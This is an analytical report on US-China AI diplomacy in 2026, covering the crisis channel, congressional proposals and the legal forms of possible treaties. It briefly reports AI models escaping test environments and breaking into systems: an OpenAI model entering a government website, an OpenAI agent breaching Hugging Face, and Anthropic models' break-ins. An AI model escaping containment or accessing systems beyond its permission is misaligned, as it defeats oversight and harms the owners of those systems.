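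Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, but Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. A binding agreement on "super intelligence" could cover every chatbot or no existing system, depending on which meaning a court or an inspector applied.

The Chinese text adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". It is unclear whether officers would use the military line, the AI channel or both if a military AI system caused an accident.

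The AI channel is barely defined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that there was still nothing public on who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what either side should do after an alert.

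An incident at OpenAI shows how hard it would be to set the threshold. The company disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered nonpublic parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. It found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If the website had been Chinese, American officials would have had to decide whether to call Beijing about an event that did no known harm but looked like an intrusion by an American company. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical failure as an attack.

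### Shenzhen, November 2026

On November 11, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported Bessent as saying that the new dialogue had begun. By November 17, two weeks before the deadline in both fact sheets, neither government had announced a date for the dialogue's next exchange. Yonhap had taken the American wording to refer to the leaders' meeting at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. By that reading, the exchange took place on November 19, when Trump and Xi discussed AI there. Neither China's account of that meeting nor Bessent's remarks the next day mentioned a separate session between officials, so it is unclear whether the dialogue has met as a working body since the September summit.

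The leaders left Shenzhen with two new understandings on AI, both known to the public mainly from American interviews. Trump told NBC that they thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails". According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he added that they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum. The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

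Bessent gave two versions of the second understanding on CNBC on November 20. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. In the other, both sides had agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. Both quotations come from AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

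The two versions would have different effects. A Pentagon directive reissued in 2023 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but after a special review it lets commanders use weapons that pick and attack targets without further human input. A rule covering any military decision would forbid some of those weapons, while one covering only the start of a major operation would forbid almost nothing that either military is likely to want, since governments do not normally let software decide whether to start a war.

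China's main account of the meeting does not confirm either version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. It does not mention military decisions or any agreement on AI. Chinese officials may accept Bessent's account but have chosen not to publish it, or they may think Xi only stated a general principle. More than a week after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

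The talks did not soften American policy on chips. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship, and they were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Why none of it was binding

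Most of these promises did not need the force of law. A president can send officials to talks, open a telephone line or restate existing policy on nuclear weapons without changing the law. A binding agreement would have added work and political risk for little practical gain.

A treaty would also have forced negotiators to settle questions both sides preferred to leave open: how to define an AI incident, whether to write "any" military decision or a "major" operation, and what to call the technology. Verification would have been another problem, because although an American company can sometimes trace a hack to China, an outsider can hardly tell whether a human or a program approved an attack. Senators who rejected the test ban because small explosions were hard to detect would have had an easier case to make against a treaty on human control.

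American law gives presidents another reason to avoid binding promises on military AI. If "armaments" in section 33 of the 1961 arms control act includes AI, a binding version of the Shenzhen understanding might have needed approval from the Senate or both houses. A political commitment arguably avoids the question of whether such approval is required.

Biden's party had 51 senators when he met Xi in 2023, 16 short of the 67 votes needed to approve a treaty. Trump has more leeway with Republicans, but he has refused new limits on American AI, so he has had nothing he would want to make binding. Nonbinding agreements also give China flexibility. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over US weapons sales to Taiwan, which it could do without breaking any agreement.

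The record after a change of president is mixed. Trump's officials restated the 2015 pledge, but the hacking later resumed. The Geneva talks did not usefully carry over, because Trump's team started again 16 months into his term with a different agenda and different people. The Lima statement is harder to judge. Bessent's account of Shenzhen applies the same principle to many more decisions, but he did not mention the earlier promise in the remarks AsiaOne carried. No new president has yet inherited the 2026 understandings.

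### What Congress did

Congress had no scheduled vote on any of these understandings. The laws that let Congress review the Iran deal and nuclear cooperation agreements do not cover AI. To stop the AI talks, Congress would have had to pass a new law, probably over a veto, and it has not done so.

Members of Congress could still criticize these agreements. Days after the 2015 pledge, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee he doubted China would keep it, and several Republicans said Obama should have imposed sanctions instead. In May 2026, Semafor found that opinion on the AI talks did not divide neatly by party. Some people distrusted China but saw value in a channel, while others thought talking could backfire. Since then, members worried about Trump's dealings with Xi have focused on chips, and 17 senators have asked for a formal agreement on AI rather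 than an end to the talks.

Congress supported the same principle on nuclear weapons. The defense bill that Biden signed in December 2024, five weeks after Lima, made it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. Members of both parties voted for the bill, though it also covered many other subjects. A promise to China is probably safest in Congress when Congress already wants the same policy for its own reasons.

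Congress may not know exactly what Trump agreed to in November, because the reporting law does not clearly require officials to write down nonbinding oral promises. If the only record of the Shenzhen understanding is a private note of the conversation, senators may have to rely on the television interview, as the public does.

### Promises without enforcement

Critics of these pledges can point out that when relations soured, China resumed commercial hacking, according to American officials, and broke off the nuclear talks because of a dispute over Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defense minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. An AI incident is likely to happen when relations are similarly strained, and nothing obliges either side to use the channel. A weak promise can also do harm by persuading voters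 and members of Congress that a president has dealt with a danger he has only discussed.

Supporters answer that binding agreements depend on officials who already know each other and use the same terms. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the September agreements emphasize working-level contact and crisis management. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) quotes him as saying this could make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects that at least a year or two of work will produce several overlapping channels instead of one arms control treaty. It argues that each country needs institutions that can test models, define levels of risk and speak with enough authority to sustain an agreement.

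The Cold War gives this argument some support. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow signed a memorandum setting up their hotline, which specified the equipment and the cable route. Less than two months later, they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war, and the first limits on their missiles followed in 1972. The contacts gave negotiators a record of written promises that both sides could check, but they did not cause the treaties by themselves, since both governments wanted limits for other reasons.

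So far the AI contacts have built up little of this kind. White House and State Department officials led the American team in Geneva in 2024, but the Treasury leads the talks now, so much of what the first team learned about its Chinese counterparts has probably been lost. Some supporters of the talks do not want them to lead to a treaty anyway. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue for a modest exchange of technical practices without negotiation, which would exclude export controls and access to American models. They think the Geneva meeting stalled partly because of who attended, and they want each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts. Their plan could make the talks more useful and less alarming to Congress, but it would not address the hardest subjects of a binding agreement.

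## Support in Congress for a binding AI agreement

Every AI understanding between an American president and Xi Jinping has been a nonbinding political commitment, and some members of Congress want more. In the three weeks before Xi came to Washington in September 2026, Democrats in both houses urged the administration to negotiate with China on AI safety, and two progressives announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Republicans have shown much less support, and no treaty can pass without their votes.

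### The Van Hollen letter

On September 23, the day before the summit, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and 16 other Democratic senators wrote to Donald Trump asking him to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on frontier AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* reproduces the letter's main passages. The senators wanted the two governments to discuss standards for developing and testing models, ways to monitor them, human control over autonomous systems, and technical means of verifying any agreement. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).

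The senators took the Cold War as their model because the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on ways to verify each other's nuclear commitments. They considered existing AI safeguards too weak in both the United States and China. The United States relies on voluntary testing before companies release advanced models. China reportedly requires testing and registration for some AI applications, but the senators were unsure how consistently it applies those rules. They wanted Congress to strengthen American safeguards without waiting for China.

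A "formal" agreement need not be binding. Trump could satisfy much of the request with a detailed political commitment, which would not go to the Senate for a vote. The emphasis on verification suggests that the signers wanted more than a joint statement, but none of them promised to vote for a particular text. Signing also carried little risk. Trump had told the United Nations a day earlier that he would not rein in AI, so the signers could be fairly sure that no treaty was coming.

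The signers included Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico, Maria Cantwell of Washington, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Tammy Duckworth of Illinois. No Republicans signed, nor did about 30 members of the Democratic caucus, though some of those 30 may still be in favor. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Senate Foreign Relations Democrats released a statement in which ten senators, including Van Hollen and Duckworth, welcomed talks on keeping advanced models away from nonstate actors.

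The conditions set by Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee matter because the committee handles treaties. They warned that AI safety talks "cannot serve as a Trojan Horse for technological surrender", by which they meant the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies. They also wanted the United States to keep its lead "in the AI race". Like Schumer and Warren, most of these senators would probably be easier to win over if an agreement left chip controls unchanged.

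### What House members asked for

House support would matter for a congressional-executive agreement or for implementing legislation. On September 18, 29 House Democrats wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, led the letter with Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs of California. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists four aims:

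- shared safety standards and red lines
- a permanent crisis channel, which the two sides would also use to report unusual events
- action against the spread of advanced AI to third parties
- contact between American and Chinese researchers

The House Democrats asked for less than the senators did. They wanted a "focused and practical" dialogue to reduce the risk of miscalculation, and a president could pursue all four of their aims without a binding agreement. The summit a week later produced a channel for AI incidents, which partly met one of those aims. Meeks and another signer, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, also cosponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would restrict chip sales to China.

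Other House Democrats wanted a wider effort. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona was circulating a letter urging Trump to lead an international drive for AI rules, according to *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules* (Gold, 2026). After the November elections, James Walkinshaw of Virginia said that dialogue with China would be necessary in the next Congress because China's Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*).

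Walkinshaw's argument does not depend on trusting China, which makes it useful with skeptical colleagues. But it is a stronger case for sharing warnings than for limiting development, because a government can fear rogue agents and still want to build the most powerful model.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, went much further. On September 3, the day of the Van Hollen letter, they announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had safety rules in place. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment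 of humanity. The first part of that definition is close to what most people call AGI, so the bill would outlaw the system that a congressional commission in 2024 wanted the government to race to build.

The regulator would be a cabinet department that would monitor frontier models, have dangerous capabilities removed and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A person who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare these penalties to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

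The bill would also make it US policy to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world". According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the United States would pursue international agreements, coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls. As the sponsors describe it, this provision sets a goal for negotiators but does not approve an agreement in advance. The president would still decide whether to negotiate and on what terms, and a binding agreement might need a vote.

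The bill would, however, reverse the usual order, in which implementing legislation follows an agreement. The limits on American companies would already be law, so a president could promise China to keep them in force without asking Congress for new restrictions. But because the American ban would not depend on China accepting the same rule, US negotiators would have little left to offer in return for China's acceptance. Sanders would answer that nobody can control such a system, whoever builds it, and that the United States should not build one even if China refuses to stop.

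Opponents attack the domestic half of the bill. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called it "a profound mistake" that would slow medical and scientific progress and keep costs higher for families (ITIF 2026). Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) makes the libertarian case that AI already in use has traits the bill would forbid. The same objection would apply to a treaty. If the two governments copied a definition that covered existing products, American companies would have to withdraw them, and Chinese officials could keep disputing which of their own models it covered.

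Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Sanders's bill, but ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on milder rules. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

### The Republicans closest to an agreement

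Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina has come closest to asking for a binding agreement with China. At an event in May 2026, days before Trump flew to Beijing, Tillis said that any deal should be "binding, that has enforcement mechanisms, and that is ratified by Congress". He reasoned that Xi knows Trump leaves office in January 2029, and that without such terms China would promise whatever it liked and wait for the next president. The event's transcript, Brookings' *US-China Competition* (2026), shows that he was talking about deals with China in general. When the moderator asked where the two countries might cooperate, he chose life sciences.

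Tillis argued for a stronger deal using the same fact about presidential terms that Tom Cotton had used in 2015 to discourage Iran from making any deal. But demanding ratification can also be a way to stop an agreement, as when Ron Johnson tried to have the Iran deal treated as a treaty. A president could test Tillis's sincerity only by sending the Senate the text of an agreement, and there is little time to do so because Tillis did not run for re-election in 2026.

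In the House, Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, has gone furthest on AI itself. He and Tom Suozzi, a New York Democrat, co-chair the bipartisan Problem Solvers Caucus. On the day of the summit, they and the caucus's AI working group wrote to Trump asking for stronger coordination with China on testing and incident reporting, and for clear consequences for AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure (Problem Solvers Caucus, 2026). The call for consequences would help a Republican defend coordination with China.

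Conservatives outside Congress have made bolder arguments. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Tech insiders are building bunkers* urged Trump to use his dealmaking skill to get a strong treaty with Xi and end a "reckless competition" that could make people lose control of AI. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, attended a conference on AI legislation with Sanders in September. A Republican senator who wanted an agreement could therefore defend it in conservative terms, as a check on technology companies and an achievement for Trump.

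Most Republicans who speak about China and AI still talk about winning. Steve Daines of Montana praised the Trump-Xi summit and called the relationship with China "too big to fail", but warned that Americans could not take China's AI effort lightly and that "it's very important that we continue to lead" (IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026)). Two senior House Republicans urged Trump to support cheap American models against Chinese competitors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Distrust of AI companies doesn't have to lead to support for an agreement. Josh Hawley of Missouri has sponsored a bill with a Democrat to make developers test advanced models with the government, and another to make joint research with China a crime.

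Republicans might also ask for unrelated concessions. Seven Republican senators, including Ted Cruz and Tim Scott, joined three Democrats in asking Trump to press Xi to release detained pastors and members of religious minorities. The same senators could demand progress on religious freedom before voting for an AI agreement, just as Congress tied nuclear trade to human rights after 1989. Democrats have grievances too. Ron Wyden of Oregon complained at the time of the summit that China had broken "nearly every trade promise". Senators who believe that will want strong verification, whichever party the president belongs to.

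Domestic AI safety attracts more Republicans than diplomacy does. On November 19, Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that seven of the 26 founders of a new House caucus were Republicans, including co-chair Nathaniel Moran of Texas. The same day, Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published a plan for AI safety legislation with Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Neither effort is about China. But if Congress gave an agency the power to test models and stop dangerous releases, a president could promise China to use that power and would need less from Congress later.

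### Counting to 67 and 60

The number of Republicans needed to reach 67 votes for a treaty, or 60 for an ordinary law, depends on how many members of the Democratic caucus vote yes. The table assumes that all 100 senators vote and that all 17 signers of the Van Hollen letter are still in the Senate and would support the agreement.

| Who votes yes in the Democratic caucus | Votes | Republicans needed for a treaty | Republicans needed for an ordinary law |
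|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 17 signers | 17 | 50 | 43 |
| The signers and the Foreign Relations Democrats | 25 at most | 42 | 35 |
| All but four of a 47-member caucus | 43 | 24 | 17 |
| All of a 47-member caucus | 47 | 20 | 13 |
| All of a 50-member caucus | 50 | 17 | 10 |
| All of a 53-member caucus | 53 | 14 | 7 |

The 25 in the second row accounts for Van Hollen and Duckworth belonging to both groups. The third row assumes four Democratic defections, as on the Iran deal. In the Congress that sits until January 3, 2027, Republicans hold 53 Senate seats and the Democratic caucus holds 47. Each seat that moves to the Democrats lowers the requirement by one if the new senator supports the agreement, and each signer who leaves raises it by one unless the successor also supports it. Of the five named signers, only Luján faced voters in 2026.

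Thirteen Republicans voted for the New START treaty in 2010. An AI treaty would need more Republican votes than that in every row of the table, even if Democrats held 53 seats and all voted yes. An ordinary law would need exactly 13 if Democrats held 47 seats and all voted yes. Only two of the 13 Republicans who voted for New START, Susan Collins of Maine and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, were still in the Senate in 2026.

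The legal form of an agreement could also decide whether it passes. Support from all 47 Democrats and between 13 and 19 Republicans would be enough for a congressional-executive agreement, if the House also agreed, but not for a treaty. An AI agreement with a president's support might fall in that range, although New START and the Iran deal did not. The first two rows understate likely support, because they count everyone who did not sign as an opponent. The fifth and sixth rows overstate it, because some Democrats would probably object to the verification terms or to anything China received in return.

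### What the public wants

Most Americans dislike China and want rules for AI. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,605 adults in March 2025, 77 percent had an unfavorable opinion of China, and 33 percent called it an enemy, down from 42 percent a year earlier. Republicans were more hostile than Democrats.

Gallup asked 3,128 adults that spring whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules, including 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans, and 9 percent chose speed. In autumn 2025, a survey of 2,000 adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built.

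None of these questions mentioned an agreement with China, and their answers cannot be combined to measure support for one. A Republican who chose rules over speed in Gallup's survey might choose speed if told that China would not slow down, but might also support a deal that bound both countries and allowed inspections. A fair poll on an AI agreement would have to state what China would give up, how its compliance would be verified, and what American companies would lose, because omitting any of these would bias the result.

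The surveys also predate the incidents of 2026. In July of that year, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic later reported break-ins by its own models. By September, AI regulation had "scrambled political alliances" among voters as well as in Washington, according to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Some of those voters care most about data centers and the environment, and an agreement with China on frontier models would do little to address those concerns.

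### Why broad support may not move senators

The Senate has gone against large public majorities before. In 1999 it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which polls found about four in five Americans supported. Few people choose a senator based on a treaty vote, so senators risk little by opposing a popular treaty. Opponents also usually care more than supporters. An AI company that stands to lose billions will hire lobbyists and follow every amendment, and a Republican who votes for a deal with Beijing gives a primary challenger an easy subject for an attack ad. Voters who mildly prefer slower AI are unlikely to put comparable pressure on senators.

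The breach of Hugging Face has already helped produce a caucus, and the House Democrats cited warnings from AI researchers in their letter. A much larger incident might persuade senators to accept limits they now reject, but that would depend largely on whom they blamed. A test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both superpowers, while the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended SALT II's chances in the Senate. An AI agent that escaped its developers' control and damaged hospitals in both countries would strengthen the case for an agreement, whereas a Chinese military attack that used AI would more likely lead to sanctions.

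A president's support would probably matter more than polls or letters. John F. Kennedy campaigned for the 1963 test ban treaty after his secretary of state signed it, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Trump has a record of toughness toward China, so he should find it easier than a dove would to reassure Republicans. Democrats might oppose a deal because Trump negotiated it, as Kreps and colleagues feared with North Korea. The Van Hollen letter, sent six weeks before an election, is modest evidence against this, since in it 17 Democrats asked Trump to negotiate a deal.

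A Democratic president would start with more Democratic votes but would have to win over Republicans without Trump's influence on them. Making chip controls permanent might persuade them, but China might then refuse the deal.

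## Three possible AI agreements tested against each legal form

Seventeen senators asked Trump for a formal AI agreement with China, but their votes would depend on what it required of American companies and the armed forces. Requests from Congress have ranged from a crisis channel to a pause in development, and three possible agreements cover that range:

- **Alerts and human control.** Each government tells the other about serious AI incidents and pledges that a human will decide when its forces use weapons.
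- **Shared testing.** Developers in both countries test their most capable models for agreed dangers before release, and the governments exchange methods and results.
- **A training cap.** Neither government lets anyone train a model above a fixed amount of computing, and each admits the other's inspectors to its data centers.

Alerts and military pledges mainly concern the two governments, but testing and a cap would apply to private companies and so depend on what American officials can make those companies do.

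### What officials can require of AI companies

Trump's order of June 2, 2026, creates a voluntary program in which companies may give the government access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) administers the program's classified benchmarks, and Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the program the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation was already testing models for security risks, but under voluntary agreements with developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

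Refusing can still hurt a company. In 2026 the administration used export control law against Anthropic, a move the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called unprecedented. OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) cites reports that only a small group of approved organizations had access while officials evaluated security concerns. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress doubts that OpenAI's consent was voluntary, given what had happened to Anthropic.

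Courts can stop informal pressure on companies. On March 26, 2026, a federal judge in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in its dispute with the Defense Department, which had designated the company a supply chain risk (O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*). A promise to China that relied on such pressure would last only as long as companies chose not to sue, or lost when they did.

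Three older laws give the president firmer powers. One is the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law for directing industry in the national defense. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) reported that Joe Biden used it that year to require companies building especially large models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. Stopping a training run would be a much bigger step. The Mercatus Center points out that the act's reach depends on its definition of "national defense", which covers military production, homeland security and critical infrastructure. A president might try to use the act to allocate chips away from large training runs, but that would mean using a law meant to secure production to prevent it.

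Export control law covers what leaves the country or reaches foreigners. For more than 30 years it has forbidden Americans to transfer technology they know will support nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, according to CSET's *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics*. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States also counts as an export. The Commerce Department can therefore make it hard for a company to sell a model abroad or hire foreign researchers. But a company that trained a model in the United States with American staff, and kept it there, would not be exporting anything.

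The third law is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which applies when the president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Trump used it to impose tariffs, but the Supreme Court ruled on February 20, 2026, that it does not authorize them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), the majority reasoned that the act lets a president "regulate" imports, but that Congress grants taxing power separately and expressly, and that none of the act's other powers raises revenue.

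The tariff ruling does not settle whether a president could impose a training cap, because a cap is not a tax. The majority even described the act as a tool for "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". But an American company training a model in Texas on its own chips may not be engaged in foreign commerce. Chief Justice John Roberts also argued that a president needs clear authorization from Congress for measures of such economic importance. Only two justices joined that part of his opinion, so it is not binding. But earlier majorities have used the same doctrine, including to strike down Biden's cancellation of student loans, and an AI company fighting a cap would surely invoke it.

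The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* ranks these three laws among the most promising for overseeing AI. It still concludes that a robust system "would almost certainly require new legislation".

If a president nevertheless made a binding promise that every American frontier model would be tested, and one developer refused, the United States would be in breach, as it was when Texas would not review José Medellín's conviction. Under international law, a gap in domestic law is no excuse. China could then suspend its own testing and blame the United States. A careful president would promise only to offer the tests, or would first get Congress to pass a law requiring them.

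### The results

| | Alerts and human control | Shared testing | Training cap with inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | 67 votes, for promises a president can mostly make alone | 67 votes, then a testing law | 67 votes, then a law with limits, inspections and penalties |
| Congressional-executive agreement | 60 votes in the Senate and a House majority | Same votes; one law can approve the agreement and require the tests | Same votes; one law can do everything, but many senators would demand a treaty |
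| Sole executive agreement | Yes for alerts; doubtful for a broad rule on weapons | Only to offer tests and exchange methods | No |
| Political commitment | Yes | Yes, while companies cooperate | Only as a statement of intent |
| Does section 2573 apply? | Not to alerts; plausibly to a broad, binding rule on weapons | Probably not | Plausibly, but the agreement needs Congress anyway |
| How could Congress block it? | Deny funds, or pass a law over a veto | Refuse to pass a testing law, or deny funds | 34 senators can stop a treaty; either house can stop the law |
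| How could a later president end it? | Alone, at once or after agreed notice | Alone, though a testing law would remain | Alone, after notice; the law would remain unless Congress tied it to the agreement |

### Alerts and human control

A president could set up a binding alert system without Congress. Nixon's 1971 agreement with Moscow on nuclear accidents and 1972 agreement on incidents at sea were both executive agreements. But officials can pass on only what they know, and much of what they know about AI incidents comes from the companies. The agreement would have to require warnings only about incidents "known to the government", or Congress would have to make companies report incidents.

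The pledge of human control might fall under section 2573 of title 22 of the U.S. Code, which forbids obligating the United States to limit its armaments "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or a further law. A binding version of the Lima pledge on nuclear weapons would not trigger the section, because it would only restate American policy. The section would plausibly apply to a strict rule covering every military decision, as in one version of the Shenzhen understanding. It would prohibit some autonomous weapons, which are armaments even if their software is not.

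The strict rule would be most valuable as a binding promise, but making it binding would probably require a vote in Congress. A president could avoid the vote by putting the alerts in an executive agreement and the rule on weapons in a political commitment. If the president instead bound the country without a vote, a lawsuit challenging that decision would probably fail, since courts have dismissed suits that members of Congress brought over treaties. Congress would do better to withhold money through the defense bill.

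Congress could also make the pledge last. O'Keefe argues that the executive branch should get congressional approval before it deploys advanced AI in the government functions most open to abuse. If Congress passed a law applying that idea to weapons, a later president who withdrew the pledge to China would still have to obey the law.

### Shared testing

The president could begin exchanging testing methods with China now under a political commitment. A binding agreement made without Congress could cover the same exchange and an offer to test any model a developer submits, but it could not guarantee that every developer would take part.

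Even the exchange has limits, because the NSA's benchmarks are classified and a good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains clues about how to build one. American engineers who explained such a test to Chinese officials might need an export license. The two governments could agree more easily on how to run a test, which models must take it and what counts as failing than on the test questions.

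Section 2573 probably doesn't apply, because testing a commercial product doesn't limit any weapon. It could become relevant if the agreement covered military models and barred the use of any model that failed the test.

Congress has several proposals for the domestic half of an agreement. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have a bill for an Energy Department program to evaluate advanced AI. Hawley wants mandatory reporting and monitoring, while Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, prefers voluntary partnerships led by the NSA, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft two days after Trump's order. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* reports that the draft would require independent verification, as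 well as transparency reports from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI safety for three years.

These proposals would not exactly match a shared standard. A revenue threshold, for instance, could exempt a small company with a dangerous model, and China might ask why.

A president could not easily hide having promised more than current law allows. The Cato Institute (2026) notes that the State Department's monthly reports must list any new legal authority needed to carry out an agreement, even a nonbinding one. Opponents would learn from such a report which bill to block.

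### A training cap, and MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed published proposal for a cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out 15 articles with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries.

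The draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many. For runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

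One H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so 16 of them would take two years to reach the ban's threshold at full speed, and about four years at a more realistic half speed. They could reach the lower threshold in one or two weeks, so a small unmonitored cluster could still break the approval rule.

Under American law, the draft would need either an Article II treaty followed by implementing legislation, or a congressional-executive agreement, with one law both approving and implementing it. Each country would have to pass any statutes needed to punish banned research, and in the United States only Congress can create crimes. Inspections would also need a statute. The 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention generally requires American officials to seek a warrant if an owner refuses to admit inspectors. The research ban would also face a challenge under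 the First Amendment, which no treaty can override. Scher and colleagues mention the closest precedent, a 1979 case over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped it before the Supreme Court could rule.

It is less clear whether section 2573 covers a cap. Supporters of the cap could argue that a model that writes software and reads X-rays is no more an armament than a supercomputer is. Opponents could answer that the cap would also bind military laboratories and keep the armed forces from having the best systems for cyberwar. The dispute has limited legal importance because a law approving the agreement would satisfy the section. The section would mainly serve as a political argument for senators who want to insist on a treaty.

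Several of the draft's clauses would be hard to defend in the Senate under any form:

- **Inspections on suspicion.** The executive council must approve them by consensus. Because China would have a seat, it could block an inspection of its own sites. Richard Lugar made a similar complaint about the test ban.
- **Amendments.** They take effect when the council agrees, so a president could change the treaty without returning to Congress. Senators would probably attach a condition requiring their consent.
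- **Force.** If there were credible evidence that a country was building superintelligence, others could sabotage or bomb its data centers as a last resort, and the target would have promised not to retaliate. The United States would be accepting this in principle for its own territory.
- **Withdrawal.** A country must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. A president could still give notice alone, but acting on it would cost far more than leaving the Iran deal did.

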